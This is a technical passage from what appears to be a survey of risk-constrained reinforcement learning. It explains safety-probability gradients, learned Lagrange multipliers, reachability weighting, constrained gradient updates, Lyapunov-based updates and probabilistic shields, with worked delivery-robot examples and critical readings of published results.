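where λ̂ is the Lagrange multiplier of the average-safety condition. The left-hand inequality holds because every policy that meets the stricter condition also meets the probability limit. For the right-hand one, note that a policy which completes a share 1 − δ of its episodes safely is safe in at least that share of states on average. Relaxing the average condition from 1 − δ/(T+1) to 1 − δ therefore admits every policy that the probability limit allows. The relaxation is δ · T/(T+1), and each unit of it raises the best reward by at most λ̂. The proof assumes that the network can represent any policy.

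For long episodes the bound is close to λ̂δ. This can be large even when δ is small, because λ̂ also depends on δ and can be large. For the robot, allowing one more unsafe state is worth 14.8/0.11, or about 135. One unsafe state is 1/31 of an episode, so λ̂ is about 4,170. The bound on the loss is then 202, while the actual loss is about 9.

If the state includes a flag that records whether a violation has occurred, the designer can apply a cost only to the first violation. The probability constraint is then a limit on expected cumulative cost, so any method for constrained MDPs can use it. The two constraints differ only when the designer leaves the flag out of the state and applies a cost at every step, which counts the same violation repeatedly.

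### The gradient of a safety probability

Most training methods for neural networks need a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived one for the probability of staying safe. The probability of a particular run is the product of its starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ. The derivative of a product is the product times the sum of the derivatives of its factors' logarithms, so the transition probabilities drop out:

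∇P(safe) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here G is 1 if the whole run is safe and 0 otherwise, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. After a safe run, training makes every action in that run more likely, while an unsafe run produces no safety update. Each action's credit depends on the whole run, rather than only on what happens after the action as in training for reward, because an early violation makes the run unsafe whatever the agent does later.

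*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the formula is a special case of the likelihood-ratio method, which works for the expected value of any bounded function of a run. Applying the ordinary policy gradient to the once-only risk signal gives the same formula.

Gradient estimates from single runs are very noisy. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and the detour otherwise. Its probability of staying safe is 0.99 − 0.09q, and at q = 0.5 the derivative with respect to θ is −0.0225. A single run gives an estimate of 0.5 after a safe shortcut, −0.5 after a safe detour and 0 after a fall. These estimates average −0.0225 but have a standard deviation of 0.49, so the robot needs about 470 runs before the standard error is as small as the gradient.

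The 2023 paper offers a less noisy version. At each step, it replaces G with 1 if the run has been safe so far and 0 otherwise, multiplied by 1 − ρ(s, a), the estimated probability of staying safe from there on. A run that fails at step 80 now provides information about the steps before it. This matters early in training, when an agent may fail on almost every run.

Chen and colleagues prove the reduction in variance only for a simplified sum that leaves out the ∇ log π factors, and they call the claim for the full estimate an intuition. In the robot example, the standard deviation falls only from 0.49 to 0.47, even with exact probabilities.

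Subtracting a baseline from G helps much more. A baseline is a number that doesn't depend on the current action, so subtracting it doesn't change the average of the estimate. Using the robot's overall safety of 0.945 as the baseline reduces the standard deviation to 0.11. If the exact probabilities are used as well, every run gives exactly −0.0225. The gradient formula in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a baseline, but the two formulas from Chen and colleagues don't.

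### Learning the multiplier

With a gradient for the safety probability, one can train the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together. Chen and colleagues call their version Safe Primal-Dual. It looks for the policy that maximises

V(θ) + λ · (P(safe) − (1 − δ))

where V is the expected reward, and it adjusts λ along the way. In practice, each round goes as follows:

1. Run one episode with the current policy.
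2. Add the reward gradient to λ times the safety gradient, and move θ a small step in that direction.
3. If the episode was safe, lower λ by δ times a step size η, but never below 0. If it was unsafe, raise λ by (1 − δ) · η.

With δ = 0.05, nineteen safe episodes cancel the effect of one unsafe episode on λ, so λ stays constant on average when the risk is exactly 0.05.

The theory covers an idealised algorithm that makes the policy nearly optimal for the current λ before each change to λ. Chen and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, the average probability of staying safe is at least 1 − δ and the average reward is close to the best possible. These guarantees apply to the average over all the policies produced during training, not to the final policy.

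The distinction matters because actions tie at the optimal multiplier. With the bonus of 20, the shortcut is best when λ is below 24.4, and the detour is best just above that. λ rises by 0.05η per episode on average while the robot takes the shortcut, and falls by 0.04η while it takes the detour. The policy therefore alternates, taking the shortcut in about 44% of episodes and the detour in 56%, and the average risk equals the permitted 0.05. But each individual policy has a risk of either 0.1 or 0.01, so a designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment has a 44% chance of getting a policy with twice the permitted risk. The designer can avoid this by keeping the policies from many rounds and drawing one at random for each run.

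Learning λ this way also causes many violations. Chen and colleagues used a step size of 0.002 in their navigation task. If λ started at 0, the robot would take the shortcut about 244,000 times, and fall about 24,000 times, before it first preferred the detour. A larger step size would speed up learning but make λ noisier.

### Results in navigation and landing

In the navigation task, an agent crosses a square map with five obstacles to reach a goal, and its reward decreases as the squared distance from the goal increases. After 250,000 episodes with δ = 0.05, the time-averaged safety had converged to about 0.95 under both gradients, and the rewards were almost the same. The version with estimated probabilities converged faster and varied less across five training runs.

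The multiplier λ settled at about 20 with the simple gradient and about 10 with the other. Exact gradients should give the same λ if they lead to the same policy. The difference may come from the estimate of future safety, a hand-built function of the distance to the nearest obstacle with only two learned parameters. If it overestimated the effect of actions on safety, a smaller λ would be enough. A λ of 20 also implies that, over some stretch of training, the agent had about 10,000 more unsafe episodes than a 5% risk allows, because λ started at 0 and only unsafe episodes raise it.

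To compare the two kinds of constraint, Chen and colleagues trained policies with a range of fixed weights on either average safety or whole-episode safety, then tested each policy on 500 episodes. At the same level of whole-episode safety, the policies trained on whole-episode safety generally earned more reward. The same was true in a harder version with one large obstacle and a less flexible policy.

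They also trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the landing, again with a target of 95%. Without a constraint, 84.3% of landings were safe. A limit on cumulative cost raised this to 89.0%, the simple probability gradient to 93.3%, and the version with estimated probabilities to 95.3%. Only the last version met the target, and its reward was close to that of the unconstrained lander.

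The final comparison used two tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated navigation problems, with ten training runs for each method.

| Constraint | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: safety | CarGoal1: return | CarGoal1: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.79 | 80.59% | 17.65 | 79.88% |
| Cumulative cost | 5.63 | 89.39% | 7.85 | 89.38% |
| Probability | 6.76 | 94.30% | 14.62 | 99.06% |

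The probability constraint gave a higher return and higher safety than the cost limit on each task. On PointGoal1, though, the standard deviations of the returns are about 6, so a difference of 1.1 means little. On CarGoal1, the standard deviation of safety is 39.94 points without a constraint and 29.81 points with the cost limit. These are almost exactly the values that would result if two of the ten unconstrained policies, and one of the ten with a cost limit, were never safe and the rest nearly always were. The difference in safety between the methods may therefore come from one or two failed training runs. The probability constraint had no such failures, which still counts in its favour, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages.

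### Weighting reward by the chance of staying safe

In some states every policy is likely to cause a violation. If the constraint applies there too, λ keeps growing and the penalty can overwhelm the reward everywhere else. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called RESPO, which uses an estimated probability of violation, p(s), to decide how much the reward counts in each state. It minimises the average over starting states of

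(1 − p) · (−V + λ · V_c) + p · V_c

where V is the expected reward and V_c is the expected discounted cost of violations. Where p is 0, the agent pursues reward and pays λ for each unit of cost. Where p is 1, it ignores reward and tries to get out of danger with as little damage as possible. In deterministic environments, and with a discount factor close enough to 1, Ganai and colleagues prove that the optimal policy returns to a region where it can stay safe whenever some policy can do so.

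Training fits the estimate p to the discounted risk equation, but p should measure the risk under the safest possible policy, because the current policy may violate the constraints from a state where a safer one would not. RESPO is meant to achieve this by using different learning rates. The estimates of V and V_c change fastest, followed by the policy, then p, and finally λ. If p is too high in some state, the agent concentrates on reducing cost there, the violations stop, and p falls.

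An experiment with different learning rates supports this ordering. When the learning rate for p was too high, p followed the risk of the current policy. When it was too low, λ could become very large before p settled. Both settings produced overcautious agents with low reward.

RESPO has no permitted risk δ. It requires V_c to be zero wherever the safest policy can avoid violations. The delivery robot can avoid them by staying put, so p at the start should be 0 and the constraint rules out both routes. If the robot had to choose a route, the safest policy would be the detour and p would be about 0.01. V_c could never reach zero because both routes sometimes end in a fall, so λ would rise to the cap that Ganai and colleagues impose. If that cap were high enough, the robot would always take the detour. A designer who would accept a 5% risk in return for more reward cannot specify that in RESPO.

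Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO against seven other constrained methods on six simulated tasks. RESPO usually earned the highest reward and had few violations, with none on HalfCheetah, a running robot. On PointButton, a navigation task with moving obstacles, one competitor earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. Ordinary primal-dual training with a cost limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward, so the weighting by p seems to prevent the excessive caution that a zero limit otherwise causes.

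In another test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel while staying more than 0.5 metres apart and, if possible, within 0.8 metres of each other. RESPO avoided the walls throughout and kept the drones at least 0.5 metres apart nearly all the time, while the other methods shown hit the walls. The main comparisons report total costs instead of the share of episodes with a violation, so they don't show how likely the trained policies are to violate a constraint.

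### Checking each update before applying it

Primal-dual training finds its multiplier by exceeding the limit, and Ganai and colleagues list restricting violations during training as future work. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres and colleagues aim to keep every policy produced during training close to the limit. Their method, RSGF-RL ("robust safe gradient flow"), corrects each parameter update, whereas a shield blocks individual actions.

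Let C(θ) = ρ − δ be the excess risk, which is negative when the policy is within the limit. At each update, the algorithm finds the direction ξ that is closest to the direction of steepest increase in reward and satisfies

α · C + ∇C · ξ + (β/2) · |ξ|² ≤ 0

It then replaces θ with θ + h · ξ, where h is the step size. The designer chooses the positive settings α and β. The middle term is the rate at which risk changes in direction ξ. If the policy is well within the limit, C is negative and the risk is allowed to rise a little. If the policy is over the limit, the risk has to fall. The last term discourages large steps, because risk may curve upwards along the step.

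The permitted directions form a ball centred on −∇C/β, so a simple formula gives the nearest one. If estimation errors or a badly unsafe policy leave no permitted direction, the algorithm moves along −∇C/β, which reduces the estimated risk.

The inequality works because of a short calculation. If L bounds the curvature of C, a step changes C by at most h · ∇C · ξ + (L/2) · h² · |ξ|². Substituting the inequality gives

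C_new ≤ (1 − α · h) · C − (h/2) · (β − L · h) · |ξ|²

When h is less than β/L, the last term can only lower the risk, so C_new is at most (1 − αh) · C. If h is also less than 1/α, a policy within the limit uses up at most a fraction αh of its remaining allowance in each update and never crosses the limit. For example, suppose δ = 0.05 and αh = 0.1. A robot that starts with a risk of 0.02 has at most 0.023 after one update. A robot that starts with the shortcut's risk of 0.1 has at most 0.095 after one update and 0.067 after ten.

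RSGF-RL also avoids alternating between routes. It recalculates at each update how much reward to give up for safety, rather than learning a separate multiplier. With exact gradients, the robot can settle on the 44/56 mix, where any further move towards the shortcut would exceed the limit.

In practice the algorithm has to estimate C and both gradients from N sampled runs, known as rollouts. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is within the limit, then with high probability the excess risk of every later policy is at most

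c = b₁ + ε + (√d · b₂ + ε)² / (2α · (β − L · h))

where d is the number of parameters, ε is an allowance for sampling error, b₁ is the bias in the estimate of C, and b₂ is the bias in each component of its gradient. If the first policy is over the limit, its excess shrinks towards this level. A designer who wants the original limit to hold can tighten it by c in advance. They also prove that training comes close to a point where no small change improves the reward without breaking the limit. The remaining distance depends on the biases and the number of rollouts. Such a point may be only a local optimum.

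### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

The experiments combine this rule with PPO, a training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. RSGF-RL first computes an ordinary PPO update and applies it if it satisfies the inequality. Otherwise, it applies the nearest update that does.

However, the experiments don't use the probability constraint. Mestres and colleagues report that it "tends to stall learning", possibly because the signal is sparse. They return to a cost at every step. This cost is 1 − δ/(T+1) in an unsafe state and slightly negative in a safe state, where it decreases as the robot moves away from danger. Without a discount, keeping the expected total cost at or below zero guarantees that the policy meets the probability limit, by the same argument about E[N] as before.

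But the experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, so a violation at the end of a 500-step episode counts for less than 1% of one at the start. For the humanoid, with δ = 0.1, the paper's own correction for discounting gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of a violation, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The training code gives late violations more weight than this discounting implies, because it averages costs over short stretches from all parts of an episode. It therefore controls something closer to the average cost per step than to the probability of a violation.

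The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned three skills under different safety requirements:

- **Walking:** keep the body at least 0.67 metres high, limit its tilt, and keep the centre of pressure within the area that its feet support.
- **Squatting:** keep the body at least 0.4 metres high.
- **Crawling:** keep the body and head below 0.2 metres, after starting with a limit of 0.3 metres.

Over five training runs per task, RSGF-RL learned to walk with far fewer unsafe episodes than plain PPO and eventually reached a similar reward. It also stayed within the height limits for squatting and crawling, which plain PPO broke. On squatting, it was safer and better at the task than CPO, an older method that approximates the constraint at each update. It was safer than PPO with a learned multiplier and performed about as well.

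PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did as well as RSGF-RL on squatting when the penalty had the right weight. Mestres and colleagues found that this weight depends strongly on the task and that there is no clear way to choose it beforehand. The main advantage of RSGF-RL on this task is therefore that it avoids a search for the right weight.

In the other experiment, a small Crazyflie drone had to hover at a target that moved every five seconds, while some obstacles moved at random and others flew towards the drone. A violation meant coming within 0.1 metres of an obstacle or the edge of the arena. RSGF-RL kept the rate of unsafe episodes low throughout training. PPO with penalties for unsafe behaviour did about as well at the task but was less safe, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

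Both robots then used their policies in the real world without further training, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles. These demonstrations show that the policies transfer from simulation, but Mestres and colleagues don't report enough real trials to estimate a probability of violation.

### How many rollouts the guarantee needs

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments use fewer rollouts than the theory requires and break its condition on step sizes. The size of the shortfall is easy to calculate. To keep the sampling error in the gradient below ε, except with a small probability f at each update, the theorem requires about

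N ≥ 2 · d · B² · ln(4d/f) / ε²

rollouts per update, where B bounds each component of the gradient estimate from a single rollout. Take a policy with d = 100,000 parameters, which is a modest size, since the squatting network has over 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. With ε = 0.05, f = 0.01 and B = 1, the logarithm is about 17.5 and

N ≥ 2 × 100,000 × 17.5 / 0.0025 ≈ 1.4 billion

Estimating the risk to the same accuracy takes only about 4,800 rollouts. Nearly all the others are used to estimate 100,000 gradient components accurately at once, as the theorem requires.

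For squatting, each update used 24 steps from each of 4,096 parallel simulations, less than a twentieth of a full episode per simulation. The entire training took about 590 million steps, equivalent to 1.2 million full episodes. A single update that met the theorem's condition would need more than a thousand times as many episodes as the entire training.

The failure probability also adds up over updates. Learning to squat took about 6,000 updates, so a 1% chance of failure at each one gives no guarantee for training as a whole. To keep the total chance of failure at 1%, f, the chance of failure at each update, would have to be about 0.0000017, and each update would need about 2.1 billion rollouts.

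More rollouts on this scale still wouldn't make the bound useful for the humanoid, because α is too small. The humanoid experiments set α to 0.00002 and β to 1. Even with no bias, an ε of 0.05 makes the last term of c at least 0.0025/0.00004 = 62.5, and an excess risk can't exceed 1. For the drone, α was 0.1, and c could be as low as about 0.06, but a bias of only 0.001 in each of 100,000 gradient components would raise that minimum to about 0.72. Mestres and colleagues don't have tight estimates of the actual biases, which come from PPO's shortcuts and from the learned cost estimates. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the low rates of unsafe episodes in their tests.

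## Keeping risk within the limit during training

A policy that meets its risk limit at the end of training may have exceeded it many times while learning. With the learned multiplier of Chen and colleagues, the delivery robot would fall about 24,000 times before it first preferred the detour. In a simulator, these falls only use up computing time, but when a robot learns in a real building, every policy it uses during training must stay within the limit.

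Even if every policy used in training stays within the risk limit, accidents can still happen. If each policy has a 0.05 risk of failure per episode, a training run of 250,000 episodes will have about 12,500 failures. A designer who can't accept that many needs to set a much lower limit during training or train in a simulator.

A training method can enforce the limit on each policy update, as RSGF-RL tries to do, or on each action before the agent takes it.

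### Updates that respect a bound on the remaining risk

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-Based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a policy that already meets the limit and permit only updates that preserve a bound on future cost. The bound is a Lyapunov function, which in control theory is a quantity that never increases as a system runs. Huh and Yang apply the same construction to the probability of entering a bad state. The function L gives each state a number, and it has to meet three conditions:

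- L(s) = 1 if s is a bad state
- Σₐ π(a | s) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · L(s′) ≤ L(s) in every ordinary state
- L(s₀) ≤ δ at the start

Any policy π that satisfies the second condition has a risk of at most δ. Under such a policy, the average of L over the agent's possible states never exceeds L(s₀). Each run that has entered a bad state contributes 1 to that average and no run contributes less than 0, so the share of failed runs can't exceed L(s₀).

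The current policy's risk ρ is one possible choice of L. But then an update may not raise the average risk in any state, even if the limit leaves plenty of room. To use that room, the method adds a small amount ε for every remaining step:

L(s) = ρ(s) + ε · T(s), with ε = (δ − ρ(s₀)) / T(s₀)

Here T(s) is the expected number of steps until the episode ends. Under the current policy, L falls by ε per step on average, and the new policy may use up that margin.

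For the robot, suppose that δ is 0.05, the delivery bonus is 20 and the starting policy always takes the detour. Then ρ is 0.01, T is 20 and ε is 0.002. L is 0.01 + 19 × 0.002 = 0.048 one step along the detour and 0.1 + 0.002 = 0.102 one step along the shortcut. The average of L must be at most 0.05, so the new policy can take the shortcut on at most 3.7% of runs. The limit itself would allow 44%. The method is stricter because it spreads the margin over all 20 steps of the detour, although the robot has a choice only at the first.

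Repeating the calculation from each new policy closes one twelfth of the remaining gap per update, so the shortcut's share reaches 40% after 27 updates. This is slow, but every intermediate policy meets the limit.

### Exploring the edge of the safe region

Huh and Yang use these updates to find where an agent can be safe, rather than to maximise a reward. Their safe set contains the states from which the current policy's risk is at most δ. Each update must keep the risk at or below δ in all of those states, so the set cannot shrink.

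A cautious agent seldom visits the edge of its safe set, so its risk estimates there stay poor. Huh and Yang therefore train a second policy that takes as much risk as the Lyapunov conditions allow, and use it to collect data. In their example, an agent moves along a row of five cells. It has learned that moving left is safe in the first three, and it treats the other two, which it has never visited, as certain to lead to failure. In the third cell it can still move right with probability δ, because even if the fourth cell does lead to failure, the risk is at most δ. If the agent returns safely, the estimate for the fourth cell improves and the safe set expands.

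The method needs no model of the environment, but it needs a safe starting policy, episodes that always end, and exact values for risk and remaining time. Huh and Yang claim safety throughout training only when there is no approximation error. Their version for neural networks turns the Lyapunov conditions into a penalty with a learned multiplier for each state, so it loses the guarantee. The listed procedure for that version also doesn't require a safe starting policy.

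They tested both versions with a permitted risk of 0.2 and compared them with an agent trained to minimise risk without the Lyapunov conditions. On a simple problem of controlling position and velocity, the exploring agent correctly identified 44% of the true safe set on average, against 34% for the comparison agent. On a simulated robot arm, the best exploring agent identified 77.7% of the safe set. The share of states wrongly classed as safe averaged 4.1% with exploration and 7.3% without.

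These results support the exploration scheme better than the safety claim. On the first problem, all the agents stayed within the permitted risk, including those without the Lyapunov conditions, so the test couldn't show that the conditions prevent violations.

### Blocking actions above a cut-off

A shield checks each action as the agent proposes it and replaces those that fail. Classical shields block every action that could ever lead to a bad state. Such a shield would block both of the delivery robot's routes and leave the robot at the start.

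Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a comparison of probabilities. Their shield works in three steps:

1. Build an MDP that contains only what matters for safety.
2. For each state and action, compute the least achievable risk, meaning the probability of entering a bad state if the agent takes this action and then always acts as safely as possible.
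3. Block the action if κ times its least achievable risk exceeds that of the safest action in the same state.

The designer picks the cut-off κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with κ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action is always allowed, so at least one action remains. But κ limits an action's risk only relative to that of the safest action. The robot's safest action has a risk of 0, so any κ above 0 blocks both routes. If the robot had to take one of the two routes, the shield would permit the shortcut whenever κ was at most 0.1, regardless of the risk limit the designer intended.

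An absolute cut-off can let the total risk rise far above the cut-off, even though it looks closer to a risk limit. Suppose a corridor has ten doors, and at each one the robot can either stop for good without risk or dash through with a 5% chance of a collision. A shield that permits any action with a least achievable risk of up to 0.05 permits every dash, because the robot could always stop afterwards. A robot that dashes through all ten doors has a risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

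Relative cut-offs also allow risk to accumulate. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the last step carries an unavoidable 10% risk and each of two earlier choices can add another 10%. With κ = 0.5, the shield permits both risky choices, because each one alone raises the risk to 19%, and half of that is below the unavoidable 10%. Taking both brings the total risk to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

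Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the requirement with high probability. They consider assuming the worst about later decisions instead, but this can leave the agent with no permitted action.

They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, learning the ghosts' behaviour from small mazes and computing risks 10 steps ahead. The table covers 300 training games for each maze.

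| Maze | Win rate, no shield | Win rate, shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, 2 ghosts | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, 3 ghosts | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, 4 ghosts | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

A game ends when Pac-Man has eaten all the dots or a ghost catches him, so the shielded agent must still have been caught in 16% of games in the smallest maze and in practically all games in the largest. The shield raised the score by delaying capture. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking 10 steps ahead isn't enough to avoid being encircled. Leaving the dots out of the safety model reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², but computing the shield for the largest maze still took about six hours.

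### Why a shield can't be both safe and unobtrusive

A shield would work better if it tracked the risk the agent has already taken, but Heck and colleagues show that even a complete record of the current run isn't enough to keep risk within the limit.

Suppose the permitted risk is 0.5, and chance sends the agent into one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room it can crash or stay safe. A policy that crashes in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but one that crashes in both has a risk of 1. When the agent proposes to crash in the first room, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done in the second room, which the shield never observes. Blocking the crash may interfere with a policy that meets the limit, but permitting crashes in both rooms allows a policy that breaks it.

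Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can both keep every policy's risk within the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. With a limit of 0, the classical shield does both.

Their *optimistic* shield keeps the second of these properties. It adds up the *incurred risk* along the run:

incurred risk = Σ (probability of getting this far) × (least achievable risk after the choice − least achievable risk before it)

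The shield permits a choice as long as the sum is at most δ minus the least achievable risk at the start. In the corridor with ten doors, the sum after n dashes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If the permitted risk is 20%, the shield allows four dashes (18.5%) but blocks a fifth, which would raise the sum to 22.6%, so the robot would have to stop after the fourth.

The calculation is exact for the corridor because there is only one way to reach each door. When runs branch, the optimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent acts as safely as possible on all the other branches. For example, a robot might enter one of twenty corridors at random, with equal probability, and be able to take an action in each that is certain to end in a crash. The incurred risk is 1/20 × 1 = 0.05 in every corridor, so a shield with a limit of 0.05 permits the crash in all twenty, and the total risk is 100%. This shield is proven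 only to keep the choices seen on any one run consistent with some policy that meets the limit.

The *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst case for the other branches and permits risky actions only once the agent has been cautious enough elsewhere on the run. It guarantees the limit for every policy, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as the classical shield.

### Shields built from recorded behaviour

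To get a guarantee with less interference, Heck and colleagues build a shield from recorded choices. They start with the classical shield and consider the recorded choices one at a time. For each, they compute the risk of the worst policy that the shield would permit if the choice were added, and add it only if that risk is within the limit. In the example with two rooms, the shield permits crashing in whichever room appears first in the records, but not in the other, because permitting both would exceed the limit. The final shield depends on the order in which the choices are considered, but every shield in the sequence guarantees that the risk stays within the limit.

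An agent without records can start under the classical shield and extend it after each episode. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may permit it from the next episode on. Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield during an episode, though it would seem more efficient, can let through policies that exceed the limit, because the shield would make a separate exception for whichever room the agent had reached.

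The next table gives results for agents trained for reward alone. The drone delivers parcels among obstacles, and the power manager serves requests before a battery runs out. Without a shield, their risks are 0.240 and 0.479. The fixed cut-off is an additive variant of Jansen and colleagues' rule.

| Shield | Drone, limit 0.2: risk | Drone: actions allowed | Power manager, limit 0.05: risk | Power manager: actions allowed |
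|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0 | 20.7% | 0 | 77.1% |
| Fixed cut-off | 0.240 | 100% | 0.479 | 100% |
| Extended after each episode | 0.160 | 53.8% | 0.047 | 83.9% |
| Built from records | 0.200 | 65.6% | 0.050 | 84.8% |

The fixed cut-off blocked no actions in either case, and risk exceeded both limits. The other shields all kept risk within the limits, and the two constructed ones allowed more actions than the classical one. But for a drone that acted at random, the constructed shields allowed almost no extra actions.

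These tests used agents whose behaviour was already fixed, and the comparison reports the share of actions allowed, not the reward, so they don't show how much an agent would learn under such a shield. All the shields require the full MDP, including its transition probabilities. But the guarantee holds for any policy, so it would cover an agent that changes its behaviour between episodes.

### Letting the agent divide its allowance

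The agent can avoid the problem of the two rooms by committing in advance to how much risk it will take in each. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this commitment part of the action. As in the modified Bellman equation for Haviv's example, every state includes the remaining risk allowance, here called the safety level q, which starts at δ. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities and a safety level for every possible next state. The average of these levels must be at most q, and each level must be at least the lowest risk achievable from its state.

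A bad state has a least achievable risk of 1, so its level has to be 1. This gives q the same properties as the Lyapunov function L, and the same averaging argument shows that the risk is at most δ. Here the agent chooses the levels instead of taking them from an earlier policy. The robot can assign 0.1 to the shortcut, 0.01 to the detour and 0 to staying put, and use the 45/50/5 mix immediately, because 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

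In the corridor with a limit of 0.2, each successful dash changes the level from q to (q − 0.05)/0.95. After four dashes the level is about 0.018, so the robot can attempt the fifth door with probability 0.018/0.05, or about 36%, which brings its total risk to exactly 0.2.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy whose choices depend only on the state and its level respects the limit, both during and after training. They also prove that the best such policy is as good as the best policy for the original problem, provided that the method uses the exact least achievable risks. If it uses upper bounds instead, the loss shrinks as the bounds tighten, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. Underestimates would break the guarantee, so the method uses a version of value iteration that computes bounds from both sides. Ordinary value iteration approaches the true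 risk from below and can therefore underestimate it.

The agent needs to know in advance the transition probabilities of everything that affects safety, but not the rewards. In tests on grid worlds, a streaming buffer and a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 safety-relevant states, the shielded agent kept its risk within limits of 0.001 to 0.05 throughout training. It earned considerably more reward than two standard constrained methods in every task. On a grid where the direct path led through lava, it learned much more slowly than an unconstrained agent, which took that path.

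*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) presents RAlph, an algorithm that enforces a risk limit by planning before every action. RAlph uses a model of the environment to build a tree of possible futures, and a learned predictor estimates the reward and risk beyond the edge of the tree. A linear program, similar to the one in the robot example, then picks action probabilities that maximise reward while keeping the estimated risk within the limit. The paper demonstrates RAlph on problems with around a million states. The limit applies only to the estimated risk, so the actual risk can exceed it if the tree or the predictor is inaccurate.

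### Recovery when the dynamics are unknown

All of these shields need a model. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proposes a shield that can also learn what it needs from experience. It trains a task policy that pursues reward and a backup policy that minimises risk. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it once and following the backup policy from then on. If the estimate is below that step's budget bₜ, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The budgets for all steps add up to at most δ.

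RECREG resembles the approach of Thananjeyan and colleagues, in which a recovery policy also takes over when a critic's risk estimate is too high. Their critic estimates the risk of following both policies together, so a task policy that takes dangerous actions can make the estimate very high even in a state from which the recovery policy could recover. RECREG's estimate depends only on the backup policy. RECREG also gives rejected actions a value of 0 when it trains the task policy. If rewards are non-negative, this makes the task policy less likely to propose those actions again.

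Splitting the budget equally across steps is very cautious. If δ is 0.05 and an episode has 30 steps, each step gets about 0.0017. The robot's detour has a risk of 0.01, all of which counts against the first step, so the shield blocks it along with the shortcut.

Goodall and Belardinelli state that the shielded policy meets the limit if the backup policy's risk at the start is below δ and the shield checks each action correctly. But their proof doesn't add the backup policy's own risk to the budgets. For example, suppose δ is 0.05 and the first two steps have risk budgets of 0.01 and 0.04. The backup policy acts first and enters one of two corridors with equal probability. One corridor has an unavoidable risk of 0.08. In the other, the backup policy would be safe, but the task policy takes an action with a risk of 0.03, which is within its budget. The backup policy's risk at the start is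 0.04, so both conditions hold, but the total risk is ½ × 0.08 + ½ × 0.03 = 0.055, which exceeds δ.

The gap in the proof closes if the budgets bₜ add up to at most δ minus the backup policy's starting risk. Each permitted action adds at most bₜ to the risk of following the backup policy throughout, so the total risk is at most the starting risk plus the sum of the budgets, which is within the limit δ. The gap matters only where the backup policy isn't perfectly safe.

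In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli prefer to carry unused budget forward, subtracting only the chance of an immediate violation at each step. In the same example, the first step has no chance of an immediate violation, so the task policy could use nearly the full 0.05 in the second corridor, and the total risk could approach 0.065.

What RECREG guarantees also depends on what the designer knows:

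- **Known transition probabilities.** The shield computes the risks exactly, and the guarantee is meant to hold from the first episode.
- **Estimated transition probabilities.** The guarantee holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
- **No model.** The agent learns the risks directly by Q-learning, and the guarantee holds once the estimates have converged.

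All three versions assume that an action which is too risky reveals this within some finite number of steps, H.

When the probabilities are estimated, the required number of visits to each state and action grows as (H/ε)² · |S| · log(|A| · |S| / f), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the permitted error in the risk and f is the chance that the estimates are wrong. With 100 states, 4 actions, H = 10, ε = 0.005 and f = 0.01, this is about 4 billion visits each, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The visits have to include the dangerous actions, so an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings has to take risks that the shield can't yet assess. Neither of the last two versions guarantees safety during that period.

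In tests on small environments, RECREG met the required safety probability in almost all cases, and it fell short mainly in the larger of these environments. The main comparison averages the last 100 training episodes, so it doesn't measure violations early in training, when the guarantees are weakest.

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the version with known probabilities to the 2025 shield.

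| Task | Required safety | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | 2025 shield: return | 2025 shield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

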